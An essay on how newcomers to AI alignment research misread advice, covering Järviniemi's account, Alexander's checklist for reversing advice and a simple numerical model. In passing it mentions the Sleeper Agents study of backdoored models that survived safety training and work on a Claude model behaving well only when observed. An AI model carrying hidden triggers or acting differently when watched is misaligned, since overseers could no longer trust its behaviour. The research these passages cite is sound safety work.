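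Nanda and Benson-Tilsen would still give different advice to a newcomer who has mastered the basic techniques, cares only about the core problem, and has several years to spend. Their longer-term goals are fairly close, since Nanda also wants research to make AGI go well. He would give the newcomer a proxy task on today's models, and he thinks the set of important questions that can be studied this way has grown a lot in a year. Benson-Tilsen thinks such work hardly builds towards understanding how to align an AGI, because nobody has properly addressed basic questions such as what values are. Their advice differs because they disagree about whether work with short feedback loops can reach the core of the problem.

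This disagreement is narrower than it looks. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some current research is good and helps people see the risks of AI. He says really good work of this kind is arguably more important now than true alignment research, because it may help slow the development of more capable systems. Nanda says interpretability won't solve safety by itself. So both could approve of the newcomer's experiments while disagreeing about what the experiments achieve.

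The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives Nanda some support, since it turned the worry that models behave well only when observed into something researchers could measure and partly correct. Benson-Tilsen could reply that the approach worked on one present-day model and explains nothing about what a much more capable system would want. To settle the question, researchers would need to see whether findings from stand-in tasks still hold as models become more capable, and whether anyone who keeps working on the basic questions produces an idea that experimenters need. Benson-Tilsen says his position is basically a guess about method, which makes it hard to find exactly where he and other researchers disagree.

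## What happens when newcomers misapply research advice?

Advisers rarely hear from the people their advice harmed. A few newcomers have publicly described how advice that seemed sound misled them, and mentors have described other cases. The fullest account is by Olli Järviniemi, a Finnish mathematician with a PhD in number theory, who posted it on LessWrong under the name Loppukilpailija.

### Starting from nothing

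He called the post a *rant on LW culture about how to do research*. It dates from about January 2024, since a follow-up refers to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper, published that month, as very recent. He had just joined an alignment research programme and was looking back at slogans he had picked up on LessWrong.

Yudkowsky wrote that he worked out his list of reasons to expect disaster "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had prompted him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Yudkowsky's view, wrote that most safety researchers chose easy, predictable work that was sure to produce a paper. Other posts told readers to focus on the hard part first, or described worlds in which building, testing and improving something would fail.

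Järviniemi took all this to mean he should work out how to align a superintelligence. He couldn't, and he ended up doing nothing, or things only loosely related to preventing disaster. Each slogan had put him off one of the usual ways to begin. The null string put him off building on other people's work, and the jibe about papers put him off projects of a manageable size. The warning about trial and error made experiments look pointless, and "hard part first" put him off studying simplified versions of the problem.

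The slogans had lost their conditions on the way to him. Yudkowsky was doubting people who needed someone else to persuade them that AI was dangerous, which has little to do with whether a researcher should use earlier results. "Hard part first" makes sense when the hard part can give a verdict reasonably soon. The earlier rule for ordering checks puts first whichever has the highest chance of failure per day. If deriving a complete alignment method takes 1,000 days and is 99% certain to fail, the chance per day is about 0.001. A two-week experiment with a 30% chance of sinking the same plan has a chance per day of about 0.02, so it should come first. (Benson-Tilsen would object that most current experiments can't sink the plan at all. If he is right, the second figure is much too high.)

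Watching people do alignment research changed Järviniemi's mind. They relied heavily on prior work, ran experiments, and aimed to leave things slightly better than before. He heard someone say they had expected alignment to need brilliant ideas, but it was more like doing a lot of slightly annoying things. He thought *Sleeper Agents* fitted this description. In that paper, researchers planted hidden bad behaviour in language models and showed that standard safety training failed to remove it. He thought the work was really good, but saw no stroke of genius in it. The researchers had combined a dozen fairly obvious ideas, designed the experiment carefully and carried it out. He added that the ideas were obvious only afterwards, since he hadn't thought of them himself.

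He also stopped dismissing ideas just because they would fail for a superintelligence. He now asks how capable an AI would have to be to break an idea, and keeps the idea if it could work for systems of roughly human level.

He spent much of his first week reading printed copies of Evan Hubinger's posts line by line. He found it silly that he had flown to the San Francisco Bay Area to do this, because the posts were free online. The programme seems to have corrected him by showing him respected people doing ordinary research, which made it feel permissible, rather than by supplying information. He advises others to choose a researcher and read a dozen or more of their posts just as carefully. This may help someone at home less, because they won't see respected people doing ordinary research.

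Järviniemi said he was describing how the slogans had affected him, not what their authors meant. One commenter agreed with him but saw "kernels of truth" in the slogans and suggested asking how researchers could test the hard part first. Järviniemi accepted this, said he agreed with much of the essay about trial and error, and explained that he was listing his own bad interpretations so that others could watch out for them.

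A second commenter defended the original claims more firmly. They argued that someone can read everything and still build their own arguments, so the claims didn't discourage building on existing work. They added that journals and conferences had standards that didn't match what was useful for alignment, especially a few years earlier, and that if no experiment is possible on a problem, moving to a different one doesn't solve the first. Järviniemi's account doesn't address that last point. It is good evidence that the slogans stopped one capable person from working, but little evidence about whether ordinary research will be enough.

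Järviniemi decided in 2024 that the field was short of people to carry out projects, because an idea takes between ten seconds and an hour while the execution takes between ten hours and a year. That conclusion is dated, because execution takes much less time and effort with coding agents. Africa argued in 2026 that judgement was now the bottleneck. A newcomer who copied Järviniemi's correction today could end up practising the part of the work that is losing value fastest.

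### Studying for too long

Nanda describes academic newcomers who make nearly the opposite mistake. They read papers for months before writing any code, a habit that works in established sciences. His remedy is the one-month limit. He calls the mistake common but gives no count and no individual examples.

*7 traps (that we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash and Thomas Larsen, 2022) describes two ways newcomers spend too long studying before they do research. Some think they have to catch up with the literature before they can have ideas of their own. Others spend years on mathematics and computer science, for instance by trying to finish everything in Wentworth's study guide. In that case the advice itself helped cause the problem, because readers treated a guide to useful subjects as a syllabus to complete. Akash and Larsen think a newcomer can get close to the frontier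 of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. They recommend learning linear algebra, differential calculus, probability and basic machine learning very well, and picking up the rest as the work requires it.

In a post on independent research, Wentworth wrote that the necessary skills probably meant graduate-level education, and that researchers should have a broad technical background. A PhD student commented that PhD programmes become narrower every year, so only the first couple of years are useful preparation for alignment. The student was by then in the seventh year, working on a thesis that was very unlikely to apply to alignment, and warned readers not to end up the same way. Wentworth strongly agreed, and said he sometimes jokes that dropping out of a PhD is one of the field's most widely recognised credentials.

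One reader of the seven traps disagreed that long study is a trap, arguing that innovations in new fields have come from people with wide and deep educations that took years to acquire, and that many researchers who have made important contributions to alignment have PhDs. The reader also argued that since nobody is close to solving alignment, being able to keep up with existing research may not be worth much. Others replied that there was no time for long study. One reasoned that if AGI was two or three years away, two years of study would use up most of the time left.

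That reply depends on a forecast, and newcomers can keep repeating it after the forecast date has passed. Someone who has decided every year since 2022 that it was too late for a two-year course has now had time to take it twice. They may have learned just as much by working, but the deadline wasn't a good reason to skip the course.

### Years on a borrowed assumption

Benson-Tilsen describes people who spend years working under an assumption they never examined. They followed good advice for newcomers by joining a promising agenda and learning from people who knew more, but they forgot that they had accepted the agenda's premises only to get started. He doesn't name anyone this happened to or say what would have helped them.

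Akash and Larsen describe the beginning of the same process. Newcomers hear that alignment consists of outer alignment (choosing a training objective that would be safe for an AI to pursue) and inner alignment (getting the AI to pursue it). They then start working on one or the other without realising that the division is only a model of the problem. Akash and Larsen also warn against adopting a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help with alignment as a whole.

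Järviniemi had made this mistake too. Before the programme he deferred to the view that researchers had to solve outer alignment and then inner alignment. Hubinger, who helped to coin the terms, had already called this presumption the biggest mistake in their formulation, and Järviniemi changed his mind when he read Hubinger's post. A training objective can be useful if it shapes a model's thinking well, even if nobody would want the model to pursue that objective.

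Benson-Tilsen could reply that Järviniemi had exchanged one borrowed view for another, since the new one came from the researcher whose posts he spent his first week reading. But Järviniemi presented the new view as a possibility he was still uncertain about, which makes it easier to drop later.

People who ask "what even is alignment?" as a pose have misapplied Benson-Tilsen's advice, because they express doubt without doing the investigation that was supposed to follow. Akash and Larsen describe a more polite way of avoiding an argument, in which two people who disagree decide they simply have different intuitions and move on. They suggest that the two people ask where an intuition comes from and whether it yields a hypothesis.

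Some of the remedies in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* would have made Järviniemi's problem worse. Akash and Larsen advise people stuck in someone else's agenda to try to solve the whole alignment problem, but Järviniemi was already paralysed by trying to do that. They also warn that anyone who insists on a clear path from each action to the final goal may end up doing nothing, and that people can overcorrect for every trap on the list.

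The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that alignment experts tend to assume newcomers are in their early twenties and know little about anything. He said people with successful careers behind them are less likely to be intimidated by authority or to blame themselves when they don't understand a text. But they may be convinced that alignment would progress five times faster if only the youngsters understood their pet field, and he admitted he had thought this himself. *Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023), a collection that includes the seven traps, is for people with up to about two years of experience in alignment, who could be any age.

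Wentworth advises people to use their unusual knowledge, but also to find out what alignment researchers have already tried. Miller's mistake was to do only the first. In a later comment on *(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment*, by a former data scientist who had spent about 75 hours on alignment, Miller wrote that he expected established researchers from other fields to bring their own distinctive bad ideas, with psychologists going wrong differently from economists or moral philosophers. He thought they might have to unlearn things before they could learn. The former data scientist wasn't sure that the advice for experienced people should differ much, and knew of no guide written for them.

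### Leaving a job to do research

The comments under Wentworth's post on independent research show that it also reached people outside its intended audience. One reader, who had just resigned and had a bachelor's degree in AI and about three years of savings, asked how to find out as quickly as possible whether they were cut out for research. They planned to try for eight weeks, write up the results and apply for a grant. Wentworth thought eight weeks was short for doing anything at all, suggested 12 to 16, and said that writing up the process mattered more than the results.

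This isn't a clear case of misapplied advice, because the reader had resigned before finding the post and could recover if the attempt failed. But the reader should have asked the question before resigning, and could have started a trial of 12 to 16 weeks in the evenings while still employed.

Another commenter worried about people who, like the commenter in the past, long for the imagined lifestyle of an independent researcher and the chance to call themselves one. Such people might follow an enthusiastic post without the savings or support to survive a failure, and the commenter thought many of them needed to be urged to be careful. Wentworth's post explains how to live on grants, so they could easily overlook that it begins with the research.

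Steven Byrnes described a slower route. In March 2019 he took up alignment as a hobby while keeping an ordinary job in industry, hoping at first only to write helpful comments. He prepared a talk for beginners, gave it once, and failed to give it a second time. His first original ideas were bad, but he had others and blogged about them in his free time for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund rejected him with advice on what was missing. Someone passed his application on, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant, and he never had a gap in employment.

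Byrnes also read Wentworth's warning about entering the field with no view of the main obstacles as applying to people seeking grants for full-time work. Someone who is only starting to dabble won't have such a view yet. A reader of Wentworth's post who missed this distinction might never start.

Warnings can also stop people from acting. In a separate post on premature advice, Järviniemi describes three scenes based on real events, in which someone takes up exercise, decides to invest some money, or plans to buy brighter lamps, then gives up after a knowledgeable friend lists the complications. A nervous reader could react the same way to a thread full of cautions about independent research, though Järviniemi's examples don't concern alignment. Järviniemi recommends encouragement instead, but a commenter pointed out that some beginners want the technical details, and a friend who can't tell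 which beginners need encouragement and which want details will let some of them down.

### Giving up curiosity to be useful

In *Please don't throw your mind away*, Benson-Tilsen describes a misapplication that is harder to notice because the person appears to be working hard. He often meets people who have just become concerned about AI risk. In a typical conversation he sketches, the newcomer is studying machine learning because deep learning might lead to AGI. When asked what they find fun, they talk excitedly about a video of an octopus making strange swirling movements and start guessing at explanations. They are interested in animal behaviour but have stopped thinking about it to make time for machine learning.

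Benson-Tilsen worries that newcomers absorb a sense of urgency from the people around them and turn it into urgent studying, which crowds out everything else. He doesn't object to studying machine learning, or to studying it fast. Newcomers can absorb the urgency even from an experienced person who advises them to keep up other interests, if that person only gets excited when they describe a plan to save the world. Benson-Tilsen thinks newcomers who arrive deferential, working through textbooks that others have recommended, pick up such signals especially quickly.

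He distinguishes urgent thinking, which people justify by what it will achieve, from playful thinking, which needs no justification. Urgent thinking can be real, but it can also be fake, as when someone rehearses arguments from a blog post in answer to rehearsed questions. He argues that play exercises the ability to find interesting problems, which a preparadigmatic field particularly needs and deferential learning hardly exercises. If he is right, people who drop their curiosity to become useful sooner lose some of the ability that would have made them useful.

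Several readers recognised themselves. One had spent two years working mostly out of duty, and felt that this had damaged their productivity and judgement. They thought most of what made them useful as an alignment researcher came from an earlier period of about six months when they followed what was fun. Another commenter explained that the damage happens because people who care about impact learn to ask within seconds whether a new idea is useful. The answer is nearly always "probably not", so they never explore the ideas next to it. In the earlier example with two tests, the quick test stopped being worthwhile once it wrongly rejected more than 80% of sound ideas. A judgement made in a few seconds could easily wrongly reject a larger share.

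A third commenter disliked the post at first, but reread it a year or two later and found that it described something they had lost. They thought its emphasis on deferring to others had put them off because their own problem didn't depend on other people. Caring intensely about a goal was enough to make them feel they had to justify every stray idea.

Advice to think playfully can go wrong too. One reader remembered being intensely curious between the ages of 11 and 14, taking online courses in relativity and songwriting and running experiments on ants. They lost much of that curiosity when they began to feel that all their learning had to serve a goal. They tried to get it back by forcing themselves to think playfully, but this made things worse. Benson-Tilsen had warned that someone who has fun with mathematics because it helps them learn is still expecting the fun to be useful.

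Other readers doubted this picture of fun. One recalled riding bikes as a child without ever wondering how the gears worked. They had picked up the intellectual kind of fun in their early teens, from books that presented it as what smart people do. If so, playful thinking may be one more thing that ambitious young people take up because someone they admire recommends it. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was defending playful thinking, which is narrower than fun. He would find it sane to skip a two-year surfing holiday because alignment is urgent, but he objects when people stop thinking about what makes them curious because they can't see how it helps.

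### How far these accounts can be trusted

All of this evidence comes from people's reports about themselves and mentors' impressions of others. Järviniemi wrote within about a month of starting his programme, when the contrast was fresh. The change seems to have lasted, since he later wrote a paper on deception by language models. But the programme gave him a mentor, colleagues and full-time work all at once, and any of these might have got him started even if he had kept believing the slogans.

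There is also no comparison group, because nobody has counted the people who read the same slogans and did well. Some may have done well because they needed to hear "hard part first." Nanda notices newcomers who read for months because they arrive knowing many papers but unable to run an experiment. Nobody thinks the people who read for months and then did good work made a mistake, and Nanda never meets those who gave up.

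Newcomers who recover from misapplying advice are probably much more likely to write about it than those who don't. Imagine that 100 newcomers stall after misreading some advice and that 30 recover. If one in ten of those who recover writes a forum post about it, and one in a hundred of the others does, the forum will contain on average 3 accounts of recovery and 0.7 of continuing failure. A reader would conclude that about 80% of people recover, when only 30% do. They would also learn a lot about what helped the 30, but almost nothing about whether the other 70 had tried the same thing.

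A mentoring programme could gather better evidence by asking all its applicants, including those it rejects, which guides they had read and how they had spent the previous six months, then following up a few years later. This still wouldn't separate the effect of a guide from differences between the people who choose it. Someone would have to hand out guides at random to do that, as Levari and his colleagues did with advice on word games.

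## When should a reader do the opposite of the advice?

People choose which advice to read, so the readers of a guide may differ from the people it would help. Scott Alexander wrote about this problem in his Slate Star Codex post *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (2014). His examples come from careers, diet and politics, but the argument applies to any advice with a plausible opposite.

Alexander lists pairs of opposite advice and points out that each half is right for somebody. Some people need to stop being so hard on themselves, and others need to stop making excuses. Some should follow their dreams, while others have a family to support and should consider petroleum engineering. But people can more easily join a group that praises their natural tendencies than one that asks them to fight those tendencies. He worries that artistic people who already think too little about money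 will read books by artists, and that practical people will read business books and may never hear the other side.

Self-selection is the tendency to seek out advice that suits what one already does. If it is strong, advice mostly reaches the people who need it least. Alexander suspected this of his own blog. He was 99% sure that the average person pays too little attention to the role of biology in society, but much less sure about his average reader. He feared that his posts were "correct, but wrong relative to readers of my blog". One commenter said that they least needed advice to expand their mind, because they most often explore new ideas when they desperately need to get down to work.

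People also seek out advice because they know they have a problem. Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy in praise of selfishness, helped a friend of Alexander's who had been too self-sacrificing. Alexander thinks this happens less often than the vicious circle, but offers no data. Similarly, a newcomer fed up with reading papers might seek out Nanda's guide because it sets a limit of one month. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of reader is more common.

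### Alexander's checklist

Alexander wonders whether everyone would be better off automatically reversing any tempting advice, that is, doing the opposite of what it recommends. He doubts that this would literally work, because a lot of advice applies to everybody. Nobody recommends more Russian roulette, since it is a bad idea for almost everyone, and a reader who reversed a warning against it would be making a terrible mistake. He therefore proposes a checklist, which in paraphrase runs:

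1. Could the people who need this advice and the people who need its opposite be about equally numerous?
2. Did the reader join the audience by choice, for instance as a fan of the blog or a member of the movement that offers the advice?
3. If so, the opposite deserves at least as much thought in this reader's case.

All three disagreements about alignment research plausibly pass the first step. On pace, some people stay with failed projects and others never start one. On reading, some study for years and others keep proposing the same few ideas. On deference, *A model of research skill* describes two opposite errors. The deferential error is thinking you need years in an old institution and a certificate before you can do research. The hubristic error is overconfidence, and the paper's example is someone who wants to do alignment research.

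But none of these sources gives the number of people in each group, and advisers disagree about the proportions. Wentworth thinks that avoiding the hard parts is by far the most common mistake. If he is right, the groups aren't close to equal and the checklist ends at the first step. A newcomer who can't judge whether he is right can't complete that step.

The second step is harder than it looks, because knowing that an audience is self-selected doesn't reveal which way it leans. A friend of Alexander's thought it obvious that people who rush into marriage don't read conservative blogs in praise of marriage. A commenter expected readers of those blogs to be slightly more reckless about marriage than average, because their community presses them to marry. Similarly, the readers of Benson-Tilsen's guide may already love deep questions and need to finish something, or they may be experimenters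 who suspect that they have been avoiding the real problem.

Alexander exempts feedback aimed at the reader personally. He doesn't explain why, but presumably someone who has watched a person work can fit the advice to them. Another commenter pointed out that this holds only if the adviser wants the person to succeed. The exemption also shouldn't cover a mentor's advice to every mentee to move faster, which is general even when given in a private meeting.

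### Nanda's version for researchers

Nanda gives a narrower warning in the post where he names moving fast as one of the most important mindsets. He says different people need to hear different advice. Some researchers get stuck in rabbit holes and need to get better at moving on, while others never do anything because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist. He tells readers to concentrate on the advice relevant to their own fault "and ignore the rest".

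Ignoring advice is different from reversing it. A researcher who can't get started should ignore the advice to abandon projects sooner, but has no reason to start clinging to projects. Nanda can tell people to ignore advice because his post covers both directions. He urges researchers to fail fast, but also warns that people who switch constantly without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. A reader with either fault can find something to follow without having to invent the opposite, which isn't true of a guide that pushes in only one direction or a single line quoted on a forum.

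Nanda's rule also works only if readers know which fault they have, and he assumes that they probably do. To use Alexander's checklist, readers only need to know how they came across the advice, which is easier to answer but reveals much less about them.

### Who gains from following, ignoring or reversing

A simple model shows how much this weaker evidence can support. Suppose a habit, such as how long someone thinks before acting, has a best level, and call that level 0. A reader's loss is the square of their distance from 0, so being 2 units away is four times as bad as being 1 unit away. Following the advice raises a reader's level by 1.

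A reader who starts at *x* has a loss of *x*² before following the advice and (*x* + 1)² afterwards, so the advice helps only if *x* is below −0.5. Reversing the advice moves the reader down by 1, which helps only if *x* is above 0.5. Readers between −0.5 and 0.5 should ignore the advice, because a full step in either direction would leave them farther from the best level.

Now suppose the habit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The population average is −1, so the adviser is right that most people need a push upwards. But the people who choose to read the advice average 0.5.

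| | Following helps | Ignoring is best | Reversing helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population (average −1) | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Self-selected readers (average 0.5) | 16% | 34% | 50% |

The adviser has described the population correctly, yet only about one reader in six gains by following the advice. Reversing it helps half the readers and harms the other half. Someone who moves down from 1.5 to 0.5 cuts their loss from 2.25 to 0.25, while someone who moves down from −0.5 to −1.5 raises theirs from 0.25 to 2.25. Because readers are spread symmetrically around 0.5, these gains and losses cancel, and the average loss would not change if everyone reversed the advice.

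The next table gives the average loss if every reader does the same thing, for audiences that lean to different degrees.

| Average reader's starting level | All follow | All ignore | All reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

On average, readers do best to follow the advice if their audience's average is below −0.5, reverse it if the average is above 0.5, and ignore it in between. Self-selection may therefore be strong enough to make following the advice worse than ignoring it, but too weak to make reversing it better than ignoring it. If the population average is −1, following stops helping once the average reader is half a standard deviation above the average person. Reversing starts to help only at one and a half standard deviations, when the average reader is further along than 93%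 of the population.

Self-selection would turn the population in the first table into the readership below it only if people who start above 0.5 were more than 30 times as likely to read the advice as people who start below −0.5. A forum might filter its readers that heavily, but a newcomer would need some reason to think so. A newcomer needs much less evidence to distrust the advice than to do the opposite.

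The model also explains why Alexander's first step is useful. If the population average were 0, so that equal numbers needed the advice and its opposite, the average reader would have to be only half a standard deviation above the average person for reversing to break even. With the Russian roulette warning, nearly everyone needs the same advice, so no realistic amount of self-selection would produce an audience that should reverse it. But the first step can mislead, because it considers the whole population rather than the advice's audience. In the first table, 69% of the population needs the advice and 7% needs the opposite, so a reader who applied the checklist would stop at the first step, although half the readers would gain by reversing.

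These results depend on how far advice moves people. If the step were 0.2 instead of 1, reversing the advice would lower the average loss as soon as the average reader was above 0.1, and ignoring it would be the best choice over a much narrower range. This suggests that a reader who suspects self-selection should reverse a little. In the readership with an average of 0.5, a half-step down would help 60% of people and lower the average loss from 1.25 to 1. A researcher can make a partial change to reading time or the length of a project, but not to a yes-or-no decision such as resigning from a job.

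If everyone in that readership knew their starting point well enough to tell whether to follow, ignore or reverse the advice, the average loss would fall from 1.25 to about 0.29, far lower than any single instruction to the whole audience could bring it. This is harder in practice than in the model, which assumes that everyone has the same best level. Some people may do their best work at a pace that would ruin someone else's.

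### Finding the opposite

The model has only two directions, but most advice has several opposites. A commenter under Alexander's post asked which opposite a reader should choose, and thought the rule added little to the familiar advice to compensate for your biases. Jeff Kaufman replied that reversal is well defined, since if advice would make someone do more of X and less of Y, reversing it means doing less of X and more of Y. He admitted that this is hard to do because people don't really think this way. The first commenter answered that decisions are usually between X and many alternatives, not just Y.

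Alignment advice often has no single opposite. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to dwell on fundamental questions. A newcomer who did the opposite could run quick experiments, join a mentor's project, pick a narrower theoretical question, or leave the field. Reversing the advice rules out one option but doesn't help the newcomer choose among the others. Another of Alexander's readers noticed that they were drawn to articles in favour of rational thinking, and wondered whether they should now read articles that promote sloppy thinking. They settled on a more sensible opposite, developing a single, well-grounded point of view instead of always looking at every side, but they had to use their own judgement to find it because the rule gave them no way to choose.

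Readers can also use reversal as an excuse. A commenter called BenSix expected that people who disliked some advice would tell themselves it was feeding their temptations, and then do what they had wanted to do anyway. A newcomer who hates reading papers could easily persuade themselves that they are too bookish and must resist advice to read more. The rule is meant for advice that the reader finds tempting, so anyone who feels relieved to reverse a piece of advice is probably misusing the rule.

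Reversing advice does sometimes work. Another commenter, primality, had few friends at school and took comfort from teen films and anti-bullying slogans, which implied that the popular students were at fault. Then she moved to a school full of people she thought were great, and still made no friends. She concluded that she lacked social skills, spent uncomfortable months building them, and was very glad of it four years later. Her story supports the idea that comforting advice can reach the wrong person. But she changed course because her old explanation had failed at the new school, which is better evidence than the fact that she watched those films.

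### Applying the rule to itself

Alexander's post is also advice that its readers chose to read, so several commenters applied the rule to the post itself. One concluded that his readers should take advice more seriously and stop dismissing it out of contrariness. Another, B_For_Bandana, argued that the blog's audience already valued self-criticism to an unhealthy degree and that a rule of distrusting appealing ideas would make this worse, while the people who needed the rule would never hear of it. B_For_Bandana added that people who readily accept appealing ideas also get benefits that Alexander ignored, such as a sense of their place in the world and strong bonds with a community.

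The objection shows that the rule can't be applied automatically, since anyone who always reverses tempting advice and finds this rule tempting should stop following it. The checklist avoids this problem because it only asks readers to consider the opposite. Some people doubt advice too much, but the recent graduate who followed each article until the next one contradicted it doubted too little. Alexander's post would have been one more article to follow, and might have made them drop the previous one sooner. They needed to stay with one reasonable plan long enough to see a result, which they couldn't do by either following or reversing every new article.

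### When the adviser is right either way

People can also use opposite maxims to blame someone. Ialdabaoth, a commenter on Alexander's post, described growing up with such maxims. When he noticed that he was wasting effort and began to give up, people told him to try, try again. When he tried again and failed, the same people told him that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting a different result. If he stopped to think of another approach, they told him to just go for it. He came to see the maxims as a trap that let others blame him whatever he did. He began habitually answering any pithy advice with its opposite, which he says won him "no friends and much punishment".

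A mentor could unintentionally blame a mentee for any failed project by saying that the mentee gave up too early or held on too long, since both are recognised faults. Doing the opposite of the advice can't help, because the mentor chooses between the two maxims after seeing the result. It helps if they agree on a rule beforehand, such as Nanda's for switching projects after each sprint. A mentee who follows that rule may still drop a good project, but the mentor can't fairly call it a lack of persistence.

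### Rules that tell cases apart

Advice to do more of something assumes that the reader does too little of it, and gives them no way to check. The reversed advice assumes that they do too much, which they can't check either. A reader would be better off with a rule that says when to do more and when to do less. One reply to Ialdabaoth offered such a rule, which starts with working out why you failed. If something unforeseen went wrong, you need a new strategy. If you didn't put in enough effort, you should try again. If the task is very hard, you should ask whether the reward justifies the low chance of success. The same commenter noted that a rule covering every case is too long to motivate anybody.

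Another commenter, Sniffnoy, thought that advisers should describe a target instead of pushing people in a direction. In the model, if the target is 0, a reader at 2 should come down and a reader at −2 should go up. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* gives advice of this kind to the writer's past self. It recommends dividing time between theory and practice 60/40 instead of 90/10, and starting with projects of one or two months instead of six or more. A newcomer who spends 90% of the week on theory can tell from the 60/40 target that the advice is to do less theory, and one who spends 10% can tell that it is to do more.

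In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, Benson-Tilsen recommends that newcomers play Builder/Breaker five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. Because this multiplies whatever the reader had planned, it adds the most hours for people who were already keen. Someone who had planned four hours would do 20 to 40, someone who had planned 100 would do 500 to 1,000, and someone who had planned none would still do none. His suggestion to begin with five proposals is easier for all three to use, because the number doesn't depend on what they had planned.

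Targets also have weaknesses. The 60/40 split is one person's view of what one person should have done, and there is no evidence that it suits anyone else. Many habits are also hard to measure. A commenter on Alexander's post admired the Talmud for giving actual numbers, which may be a little arbitrary but let people see which side they are on. The commenter tried to write such numbers for Alexander's examples and mostly couldn't. It would be just as hard to put a number on how much to trust a mentor.

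Rules that weigh benefits against drawbacks, such as the earlier estimate of how long to read before starting a project, avoid some of these problems. By that estimate, a beginner doing a short exercise should read less and a researcher planning months of work should read more, and neither has to guess what sort of person usually reads advice about reading.

A reader can also treat a slogan as a reminder of a risk. A commenter called Jack V suggested that people aren't supposed to obey proverbs. "Measure twice, cut once" reminds a carpenter of a risk, and the carpenter decides whether the extra speed is worth the risk. Read this way, "move fast" and "dwell in the fundamental questions" don't conflict, and neither needs reversing. But newcomers can weigh a risk only if they have some idea of its size, so the slogans will be most useful to people with some experience.

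### Would the checklist have helped Järviniemi?

Järviniemi absorbed slogans about the hard problem on LessWrong and ended up doing almost nothing, so he looks like an ideal candidate for reversing the advice. He could easily have answered the second step of the checklist, since he found the slogans on a forum he chose to read. Nobody had directed them at him, so the exemption for personal feedback didn't apply. His training in pure mathematics may have made him especially receptive. Nanda, another former pure mathematician, says he has struggled to act without knowing the right next step.

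The opposite advice would also have been fairly clear. In *Part 2* of his notes on the programme, he lists the things the slogans discouraged him from doing. Together they amount to ordinary research, and he later recommended something very close to moving towards them. Kaufman's definition of reversal fits this case unusually well.

Järviniemi would have stopped at the first step, because the slogans came with a claim that most safety researchers were avoiding the hard problems. Someone who believes this will conclude that the advice is needed far more often than its opposite. He changed his mind only after he saw how researchers worked. He also recalls that before the programme he would have flinched at an ordinary project and asked whether it was "Real", meaning whether it addressed the core of the problem. He now thinks this standard was unreasonably high. While he held it, he could have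 considered the opposite advice carefully and still rejected it.

So the checklist would probably have made him suspicious of the slogans some time before he joined the programme, but it probably wouldn't have got him working. The suspicion might still have helped. His practical problem was not knowing what to work on, and he later realised that experienced researchers had plenty of ideas, many of them on the forum he was already reading. If he had simply ignored the remark about starting from nothing, he could have read those posts closely at home and found a project in them. Ignoring the slogans would also have been safer than doing the opposite of each one, since he agrees with much of the argument that trial and error may fail for alignment.

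Järviniemi's correction is now also advice that people choose whether to read. A newcomer who already enjoys running experiments may find his rant a relief, which is a reason for caution under Alexander's second step. If that newcomer has never spent a week asking what their results would imply about a much more capable system, the slogans that paralysed Järviniemi might help them.

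## How can a researcher find out which advice fits them?

Nanda tells researchers to follow the advice that addresses their own fault and ignore the rest. This works only if they know what that fault is. Nobody seems to have tested whether alignment researchers do, but psychologists have spent decades comparing people's estimates of their own ability with their actual performance.

### How well people judge themselves

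In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering schoolwork, sport, medicine, jobs and other areas. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29, where 0 means that self-ratings don't predict performance at all and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, someone whose self-rating is in the top half of the group will also perform in the top half about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a similar correlation of 0.32.

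People judged themselves better under some conditions than others:

| | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|
| What they rated | A specific skill: 0.28 | General ability: 0.18 |
| How researchers scored performance | Objective test: 0.30 | Someone's judgement: 0.22 |
| Experience with the task | Familiar: 0.32 | Unfamiliar: 0.26 |
| Type of task | Simple: 0.32 | Complex: 0.20 |

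Zell and Krizan didn't formally test these differences, and the last two rows each rest on only two meta-analyses. Feedback may explain part of the pattern. The highest correlation, 0.63, was for language skills, where learners constantly find out whether they were right. The lowest, 0.09, was for nonverbal skills such as telling whether someone is lying, where people rarely find out.

A newcomer who asks "Do I have good research taste?" is trying to judge a general ability at an unfamiliar, complex task where other people's opinions are the only measure of performance. They could probably answer a narrower question more accurately. *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance* (2014) reports that people's ratings of their creativity on particular tasks were related to their performance, while their general confidence in their creativity was not.

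These correlations could make people look better at judging themselves than they are. If every newcomer read ten hours a week more than they thought, the correlation between estimated and actual reading could still be perfect, yet each of them could be wrong about whether they needed to read less. Beginners may also be especially bad judges. *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) argues that poor performers greatly overestimate themselves because they lack the skill to recognise their mistakes. Zell and Krizan studied abilities and left out personality, so their results are only a rough guide to whether people know that they give up too early.

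### Keeping a record

In a 2014 article from Iowa State University, Krizan recommends specific measures because they leave people less freedom to interpret an ability as they like. A newcomer who wonders whether they give up too easily could count how many of their last five projects they dropped before running the test they had planned.

Nanda suggests that researchers log how they spend their time, then look back and ask whether each task was worth doing and how they could have done it faster. He also recommends a weekly review covering what took the most time, what got in the way, and how to avoid repeating a mistake. At the start of each stage of a project, he advises writing a plan with a time estimate for each step, even though the researcher will depart from it. Comparing the plan with the log shows how accurate a newcomer's forecast was. Someone who planned two days of reading and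 logged nine has learned that they read for much longer than they expected, though they still need to ask whether the extra week helped.

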